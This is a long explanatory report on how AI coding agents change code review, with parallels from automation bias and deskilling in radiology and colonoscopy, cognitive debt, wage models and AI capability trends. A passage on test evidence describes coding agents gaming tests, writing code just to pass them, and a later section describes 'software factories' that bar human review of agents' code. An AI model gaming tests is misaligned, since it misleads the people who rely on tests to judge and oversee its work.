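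Descriptions of changes lacked necessary context less often than before, and respondents saw no overall change in how often authors failed to show that they had tested their code properly. The experienced reviewers in the interviews complained that the same mistakes came back, but more people in the survey said this had become rarer (32%) than more common (24%). The interviewees reviewed more code than most, and some worked on old programs that agents handle badly, so they may have seen this problem at its worst.

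Most respondents (82%) had tried using AI to review code. Of those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said it made their reviews better and 68% said it made them faster. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because the people with the most to review were the most likely to seek help. More than half of those who used AI review or saw its comments said it missed important problems at least half the time, so they still had to look for those problems themselves.

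When asked what helped most, developers most often chose a rule that authors must review their own change, by hand or with AI, before sending it to anyone else. The next most popular choice was more information about what the author intended. Both put some of the work back on the person who used the agent. Newman and colleagues note that these are opinions and that nobody has yet measured whether either practice helps. Only about 9% of the people they contacted responded, and developers with strong feelings about code review may have been more willing to answer.

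In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined records of public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. Human review of agents' code thus became more common over time, whereas programmers read compilers' output at first and gradually stopped.

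That trend is not certain. For 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had used the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes received more independent review than others when they counted that developer as a reviewer, and less when they counted the developer as the author.

### Where the time goes

In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe questioned professional software engineers who used AI (*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, 2026). Of the 158 engineers in the first round, 95 also completed the second. In the second round, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI.

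They reported spending only slightly more time reviewing code, with an average answer of 3.15 on a scale where 3 meant no change. Among those who answered both times, the balance moved significantly from creating code towards verifying it, but the average for all verification, including testing and debugging, was just below 3. Verification took up a larger share of their work mainly because they spent less time creating code.

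Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the time went into work their questions did not list. They call it *supervisory engineering work*, which means directing the AI and judging and correcting its output. An engineer who rejects three suggestions and rewords a request may not think of this as code review. Supervisory work is new, and it is part of the overhead of using AI.

In both rounds, 84% said AI had made them more productive. But the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. Several said they produced code faster while switching between tasks more often.

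People's estimates of their productivity can be badly wrong. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial of early-2025 tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and its tasks varied a lot. In larger randomised experiments, which ran for several months in companies, developers with AI completed more tasks, and the least experienced gained most.

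In open-source projects that adopted the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own, according to a study by Xu and colleagues that Vella and Blincoe discuss. Overall productivity rose, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more. Experts checked this additional work, as in Garicano's model of a knowledge hierarchy.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources published up to September 2026. Most of the sources that could be compared reported faster work at first and higher maintenance costs later. The reviewers rated the evidence for both effects as weak because some sources found the opposite. Many sources also made claims about productivity without supporting evidence. The controlled trials tested older tools, and today's agents can complete much longer tasks,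 so the gains may now be larger.

With agents, a team could write far more code but finish little more work. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week, each takes two hours to review, and the team has up to 30 hours a week for reviewing. If agents let it write 30 changes, the reviewers have time for only 15, so the team's output rises by half instead of tripling. If the changes are also larger and take three hours each to review, the reviewers can approve only 10, the same number as before. The team can avoid this by reviewing faster or less carefully, and Newman and colleagues found that many developers felt pressure to do so.

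People are producing more software. Osmani reports that in early 2026 there were 40% more new websites and nearly 50% more new iPhone apps than a year before. These figures fit the idea that demand for software grows strongly as it gets cheaper, but they don't measure the quality of the new software.

### How close coding is to machine-solved

Reviewers still find many faults in the code they receive. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of developers said they met subtly incorrect code at least half the time. The figure covers all the code they reviewed, not only agents' work. But one interviewee described a change in which AI fixed one fault and introduced another that affected how people view their mail almost all the time. The team noticed only after merging the change. Reviewers at that company still have good reason to check each change, so coding there is not machine-solved.

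An agent can save a lot of time long before people can stop checking its work. Suppose a change takes 60 minutes to write by hand and 20 minutes to check, and that programmers catch every bad change and rewrite it by hand. For 100 changes:

| Acceptable changes | Checking | Rewriting | Total | Saving compared with writing all 100 by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 minutes | 3,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes | 17% |
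| 90 | 2,000 minutes | 600 minutes | 2,600 minutes | 57% |
| 99 | 2,000 minutes | 60 minutes | 2,060 minutes | 66% |

As agents improve, almost all the remaining time goes into checking. When 99% of changes are correct, a better agent can save at most another 60 minutes, while a team that stops checking saves 2,000 minutes but lets one bad change through. Whether skipping the checks is worthwhile depends on what the bad change does. A misplaced button does little harm, but a fault that deletes customers' records could do enough harm to far outweigh the time saved.

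Passing tests is weaker evidence that code is correct when an agent may cheat. Osmani warns that an agent whose goal is to pass tests will find ways to pass them, and that tests written after the code often just confirm whatever the code does. He therefore advises writing the tests first and checking that they fail before the agent starts.

Even rare cheating would be a problem for a team that hopes to stop reviewing an agent's code. If the agent cheated on 1% of its tasks, a team that merged its work unread would accept about ten cheats in every 1,000 changes. A compiler can contain faults, but it does not produce code written just to pass a test. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a hundred changes in a row may also read the next one less carefully, which is how automation bias develops.

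People have already stopped checking the code for some purposes. In early 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* for the practice of describing what one wants, accepting the code the AI writes, and forgetting that the code exists. This is reasonable for a prototype that its author will use for a week and discard, because the author can see whether it works and loses little if it fails. Siddeeq and colleagues found that their sources described vibe coding for prototypes more often than for software in regular use.

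## Skills and understanding lost when a machine does the work below

A programmer who reviews an agent's code, or a radiologist who checks a program's marks on an image, has to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Most of them learned to do so by doing the work themselves. Once a machine does the work, they may gradually lose that ability, and people who join the profession later may never gain it.

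### Why good automation can make the remaining work harder

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and an operator watched from a control room.

She first argues that the engineers who design such a plant may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of tasks, mainly watching the computer and taking over when it fails.

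An operator who takes over from a machine needs practice in controlling the process by hand. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the machine may now control the process like a beginner.

To diagnose an unfamiliar fault, the operator also has to know how the plant behaves. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that they acquire this knowledge only by trying things and seeing what happens. The operator needs to know the plant's current state too. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for that.

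Operators take over from the computer when something is wrong, so they often have to take unusual actions. This requires more skill than average from someone who has had less practice than average. The routine work that the computer now does used to keep the operator able to do the rare, difficult work. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. The more reliable the computer, the less practice its operator gets, so she thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training.

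Watching the computer is also difficult. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal a problem, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

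The argument applies most strongly where someone must act within minutes, but a programmer who finds a fault can often spend days on it and ask colleagues for help. The argument also assumes that a person will sometimes have to do the machine's task, which hardly ever happens with a compiler. It rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence, so researchers have to measure separately in each profession how much practice on easy cases helps with hard ones.

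Researchers who measure skill loss have to distinguish it from automation bias and from a failure to learn the skill in the first place. Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark. If they would have found it with the software switched off, the cause is automation bias. If they would have found it five years ago but cannot now, they have lost a skill. If they trained with the software and never learned to find such tumours, the cause is a failure to learn. Switching the software off removes automation bias at once, but it does not restore a lost skill or teach one that was never learned.

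### Following the machine when it is wrong

In a British trial of computer-aided detection, 50 people read 180 mammography cases with and without the software's marks, and the marks made no significant difference to their accuracy. The software missed cancers too rarely in that trial to study how readers responded, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) investigated this in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*.

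The researchers assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. In the cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer in 10, only other places in 11, and nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the 60 cases with the marks and called back 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers wondered whether the cases were too difficult, so they showed them without the marks to 19 other readers, who called back 68%.

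| What the software had done | Cancers called back by readers who saw its marks | Cancers called back by readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The difference in the top row could be chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, the overall figures are 61% with the marks and 73% without, which is still a significant difference.

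Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the comparison only after seeing the surprising result. However, 12 of the 20 readers who saw the marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who did not, so one might have expected that first group to do better.

A more serious limitation is that the software missed two-thirds of the cancers in this test, compared with about a third or less in the earlier trial. In each set of 60 cases in that trial, only one or two of the unmarked cases had cancer, while six to 11 were normal. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer. Readers who had learned that an unmarked case was probably normal were sensible to rely on that experience, and nobody had told them that the odds had changed. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of what happens in clinics.

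The readers' failure to notice the change is worrying in itself. Of the ten who completed a questionnaire afterwards, eight thought the new cases were no harder than the old ones, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. If a hospital's software became less accurate, for instance after a change of scanner, its radiologists might not notice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced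 radiologists rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would be unusually bad. The experiment measures how much influence wrong advice has on radiologists, but the harm to patients also depends on how often a tool is wrong.

AI can also lead people to see something that is not there. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI alarms for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each of these groups was very small, but Dratsch and colleagues also found that experience gave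 some protection. If automation leaves future radiologists with less experience of reading unaided, they may also be more susceptible to its mistakes.

### Losing a skill: the colonoscopy studies

Researchers have to watch people work without the machine to find out whether they have lost a skill. The best-known attempt to do this was in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

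Four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 for a trial in which doctors used it on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before its introduction and three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

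Something other than AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. The additional patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded, and busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly. Zhou (2025) points out in a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, that the study has no data on inspection times, which could strongly affect how many adenomas doctors find.

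The detection rate with AI was also unexpectedly low. Randomised trials had suggested that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, but after its introduction in Poland, doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because some doctors in them may have become worse at working without it. Alternatively, a change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

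Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They had 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, their performance may recover much faster than if they had forgotten how to do the task.

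In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform after AI is taken away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured how often they found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

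| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

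The Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. AI had not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. For the inexperienced doctors, what they learned in the average of 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Learning could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held up too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

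### Never learning the skill

The clearest experiment on learning is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Most had coded for at least four years. A randomly chosen half got an AI assistant that could write complete answers. Everyone could use the instructions and search the web, and had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

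The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with AI finished the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The typical programmer working without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer using it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so programmers had to learn how it works to fix them. The groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to review an agent's work. Both results fit Bainbridge's premise that people learn how a system behaves by trying things and seeing what happens.

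How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
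| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

The experiment lasted about an hour, so it didn't test skills that take years to develop. The participants also had less reason to learn Trio than someone whose job depended on it. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect coding agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less from the programmer. They did the research through Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so they had no commercial reason to want to find that AI assistance reduces learning.

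AI does not always prevent learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter, but the colonoscopy software may have helped because it points out growths while the trainee is still searching, much as a teacher might. By contrast, a programming assistant that writes the whole program leaves the learner nothing to attempt. Reviewers in software teams also say they mentor less than before, so beginners may get less help from colleagues.

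### Cognitive debt

A team can lose its understanding of a program even if every member remains a skilled programmer. *Cognitive debt* is the gap between what a team's code does and what anyone on the team understands about it. The debt grows when agents write code faster than people can absorb it. (Some researchers use the same term for the effect of AI on one person's thinking, for instance in essay writing.)

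Haldar's *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* explains the worry through a 1985 essay by the computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur argued that what matters most about a program is its "theory", the programmers' understanding of why it is designed as it is and how it can change. The theory exists only in their minds, so if everyone who holds it leaves, Naur would call the program dead, even if it still runs perfectly.

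For example, the program at Meta that deleted old customer records had to distinguish a record it could not read from one it had failed to delete. Suppose an agent had added that rule and nobody had noticed. The code might not show why the rule was there, so a programmer might remove it a year later as unnecessary. The program would then start reporting failures that had not happened.

Haldar does not think such debt is always bad. People take out mortgages to live in a house before they have saved enough to buy it, and a young company may sensibly accept untidy code to find out sooner what customers want. Similarly, a team can save time now by not studying its code, but it may spend more time later if something breaks.

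Suppose, with invented figures, that a team merges 50 changes a month and would need half an hour to understand each one properly, or 25 hours in total. If a fault takes ten hours longer to repair when nobody understands the code, skipping that work saves time with up to two such faults a month but loses five hours with three. The calculation underestimates the time lost if later changes build on code that nobody understood, because each repair then takes longer. It also leaves out the damage a fault does before anyone repairs it.

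### When it is safe to forget

Haldar's main reply is that forgetting is the purpose of abstraction. Nobody can write an app while thinking about the compiler, the processor and the physics of its circuits. People can understand a large system only if they take most of its parts for granted. He concludes that programmers should understand "the right layer, at the right time", in as much detail as the decision at hand requires.

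The history of compilers and garbage collectors suggests that people can safely forget a layer when it has a clear contract, its failures are visible, and someone still understands what lies below it.

| | Is the contract clear? | Are failures visible? | Who knows the layer below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Yes, the language's manual or standard | Usually, through wrong results in tests | The compiler's developers |
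| Garbage collector | Yes for which objects it may reclaim, no for time and memory | Long pauses are, but extra processor work went largely unnoticed for years | The collector's developers |
| Software that marks mammograms | No, an unmarked area may still contain cancer | Often not for months or years | Radiologists, if they keep reading unaided |
| Coding agent | Only where tests or a specification cover the request | Crashes are, but subtle errors may not be | Programmers who know the language, though perhaps nobody who knows this program |

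As the garbage collector shows, forgetting can be safe for one purpose and expensive for another.

Who has to know the layer below also depends on the time available. A programmer can report a compiler fault and wait for a specialist to correct it, but a doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy cannot wait and so needs the skill personally. Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, the computer can stop it when something goes wrong. An aircraft in flight has to be kept under control, and a failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response.

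Coding agents don't yet meet these conditions for most software, although Haldar thinks they already do for some kinds of app. Meanwhile, programmers have to supervise them, a role Bainbridge thought people performed badly. Haldar describes this stage as "enough automation to create distance, not enough automation to create trust". If he is right, part of the problem will disappear where agents become reliable enough. Until then, better agents may make supervision harder, because reviewers who seldom find mistakes get less practice at finding them.

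### What might help

A common proposal is that people form their own opinion before they see the machine's. Telling them to do so is not enough. Alberdi and colleagues' readers had been told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, yet they still did worse than readers without marks. A stricter version would make readers record a decision first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Recording a decision first saves no reading time and doesn't stop AI from influencing people, but it does let a hospital see when they change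 their minds.

Warnings seem to do little to protect clinicians from AI errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Unaided work may not be enough by itself. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced, and detection in those examinations still fell. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so ordinary work may give too little feedback to maintain the skill. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would provide that feedback, although Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought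 of. She therefore recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

Employers can also watch for a decline in skill. At Zhou's clinic at Stanford, a quality programme tracks each doctor's detection rate and inspection time and helps those with low rates. A hospital that introduces AI could track the same measures for examinations done without it, which would show a loss of skill even if the doctors had not noticed one. Software companies lack such a simple measure, but they could occasionally ask programmers to find known faults in code without AI.

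Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that learners should ask AI for explanations and correct their own errors. Some AI products have a learning mode that encourages this. Working this way will save less time than having the AI write everything, so an employer who judges beginners only by speed discourages it.

Designers can make failures easier to notice. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, it might keep opening a valve to make up for a leaking pipe, so the pressure looks normal until the valve is fully open. An agent can create the same problem in software if it writes code that returns an empty list whenever a database fails to respond. The program keeps running, and its users conclude that there are no records. The diabetic eye program IDx-DR makes a failure obvious when it rejects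 a blurred photograph and refers the patient to a specialist.

Finally, a profession can keep some specialists in the lower layer, as programming has done with compiler developers. This works well for compilers because one correction reaches every user, but less well for cognitive debt, since each company's program is different and needs someone who knows it. Specialists also retire, and their successors need years of practice at work that most of their colleagues no longer do. An employer may have to pay beginners to do some tasks that a machine could do faster, and a competitor that doesn't can still hire them once they are trained.

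## Whether higher-level work will remain for people

People could move to higher-level work in the past because the machine that took over their old task could not do the new one. A compiler can choose machine instructions but not what to calculate, and a garbage collector can free memory but not design a program. A general AI system may not have this limit. The model that writes a program can also draft the specification, review the code and suggest what to build next.

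Code review, where many programmers now spend more of their effort, is an early example of higher-level work being automated. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review proposed changes on GitHub (Smith, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, 2026). After Fortran, programmers had decades to settle into the work the compiler left to them, but this time companies began to automate the next level of work almost at once.

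### When pay rises and when it collapses

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out what would happen to pay if AI could eventually do everything people do. They use a version of the task model that divides work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They define a task's complexity as the amount of computing a machine needs to do it, which may have little to do with how hard the task feels to a person. Walking over uneven ground, for example, takes far more computing than adding up numbers. As computing power grows, machines can do increasingly complex tasks.

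Korinek and Suh accept that new technology creates new jobs, but they argue that these jobs only recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If machines can already do each task in a new job, they may be able to do the job as soon as someone invents it.

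Whether people will still have higher-level work depends on how complex human tasks can get. The human brain can do only a finite amount of computing, which suggests that this complexity has a limit. If it does, machines will eventually reach the limit and be able to do every human task. If it doesn't, some tasks will always remain for people.

Pay can fall well before machines can do everything. Suppose an economy has one unit of labour and four units of machinery, and that a unit of either does the same amount of work on any task machines can do. Making anything requires every task, so extra work on one is a poor substitute for missing work on another. With the degree of substitution that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these results, where 1 is the level without automation:

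| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

At first, machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where their work is scarce and valuable. Pay peaks when machines can do about 55% of tasks. After that, people crowd into so few tasks that each additional worker is worth less. At 80%, the four units of machinery cover four-fifths of the tasks and the one unit of labour covers the other fifth, so every task gets the same amount of work. Another worker then adds no more than another machine, so employers have no reason to pay more for a worker than for a machine, even though no machine can do the tasks left to people.

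Investment can delay this. With nine units of machinery instead of four, people lose their advantage once machines can do 90% of tasks, instead of 80%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as a race between automation and investment. If human tasks have no upper limit on complexity and enough very complex ones remain, investment can stay ahead and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, however much people invest.

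In their simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over. With full automation in five years, the collapse comes after about three. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks untouched. There, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough machinery to make labour scarce again. A profession could lose its advantage for years even if higher-level work remains in the end.

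Everyone in the model keeps working, so it predicts pay and not unemployment. A "collapse" means a worker earns only what an equivalent machine would earn. That may still be a good income if AI also speeds up research and makes the whole economy more productive, although a shortage of land or minerals would push wages down again. The model assumes work can be divided into tasks, which Narayanan doubts. But the brain is finite, so human work probably has some upper limit, and the practical question is how soon machines will reach it.

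### Longer tasks and better experiments

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months.

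A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the 27-hour tasks, so someone still has to check which ones it failed. The horizon lengths are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Because the horizons double so quickly, an error of that size would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

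Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do therefore doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, which makes it risky to extend the trend to tasks that take a working year.

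The tasks may also be tidier than real work. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's rate of progress, the 33-fold gap would take about 18 months to close, but Naam finds that real-world performance is improving more slowly, so it would take longer.

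Programmers and scientists who let a machine carry out their work often hope to keep choosing what to try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability, which they call research taste. They gave people and AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The people and models could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same for all of them, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip.

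The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model counted as twice as efficient if it needed half as many hours of computing as the best expert to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

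This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the final scores alone, which have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have therefore improved much faster at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching a better one.

The experts and models received the problem ready-made, and each experiment gave quick feedback that was easy to check. AI does worse without these advantages. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is hard to do when success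 is vague or takes years to confirm.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5. They used the scores to select 92 pairs in which one proposal was preferred with high agreement. The model Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific ideas. Both tests treat people's choices as the right answer, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks.

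In TasteVal, AI has overtaken the experts at designing experiments, which is higher-level work than running them. The difficulty of checking a task's result therefore protects people more than the task's level does. If programmers move from writing code to choosing between designs, AI may quickly take over that work too where tests can show which design works best. It may take longer to take over deciding which product will still be useful in five years.

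### Software teams that do not read the code

Some software teams have already stopped reviewing code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People call this arrangement a *software factory*. Cate (2026) explains in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* that nobody in a software factory writes or reviews the code, because human review would delay everything else. The team relies on automatic checks instead.

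Cate runs a software factory with one colleague at Twill, a hiring website where members recommend people they know for jobs. Cate (2026) reports in *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* that the team merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. If a person took 20 minutes to review each change, 931 changes would take 310 hours, or nearly all the working time of two people in a month.

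Before the factory accepts a correction, an agent must undo it, show that a test then fails, and put it back. This guards against tests that would pass whatever the code did. Other agents review the change, and the system runs it against a real database and in a real browser. Dozens of other rules each came from a fault or a near miss. Most of the scripts that enforce these rules are first tested to confirm that they can fail. The automatic checks consistently cost the team more than the AI that writes the code.

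The team counts *hotfixes*, urgent changes to the live program. There were eight in August, when the new platform opened to users, and seven corrected faults. There were four in November, of which one corrected a fault and three were urgent business changes. Urgent faults fell while the team merged more changes than ever. The count leaves out faults that nobody noticed or that could wait for the next release, and a hiring site can tolerate mistakes that a hospital cannot. Cate also warns that adding such checks to an existing program is much harder than building them in from the start. Newman and colleagues mention that other programmers have criticised the quality of the code that software factories have published.

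People at Twill have moved fully to higher-level work, but only two people do all of it. They decide what checks the factory needs and find out how each fault got through. Before a release, they review changes in the site's appearance and the number of records that a database change will affect. Afterwards, one of them signs in and clicks through the site.

Larger teams are also giving up some understanding of their code. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code team, and the team has reported that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Few people would review the same change fifty times, so agents may make up for weaker judgement by repeating a review far more often than people could.

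### Reasons to keep people

Of the reasons people might keep higher-level work, accountability depends least on what AI can do. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation. Both sets of guidelines require a person to review every change and mention the need for human responsibility. A law or a professional body can require a person to be responsible even if AI reviews code better than people do.

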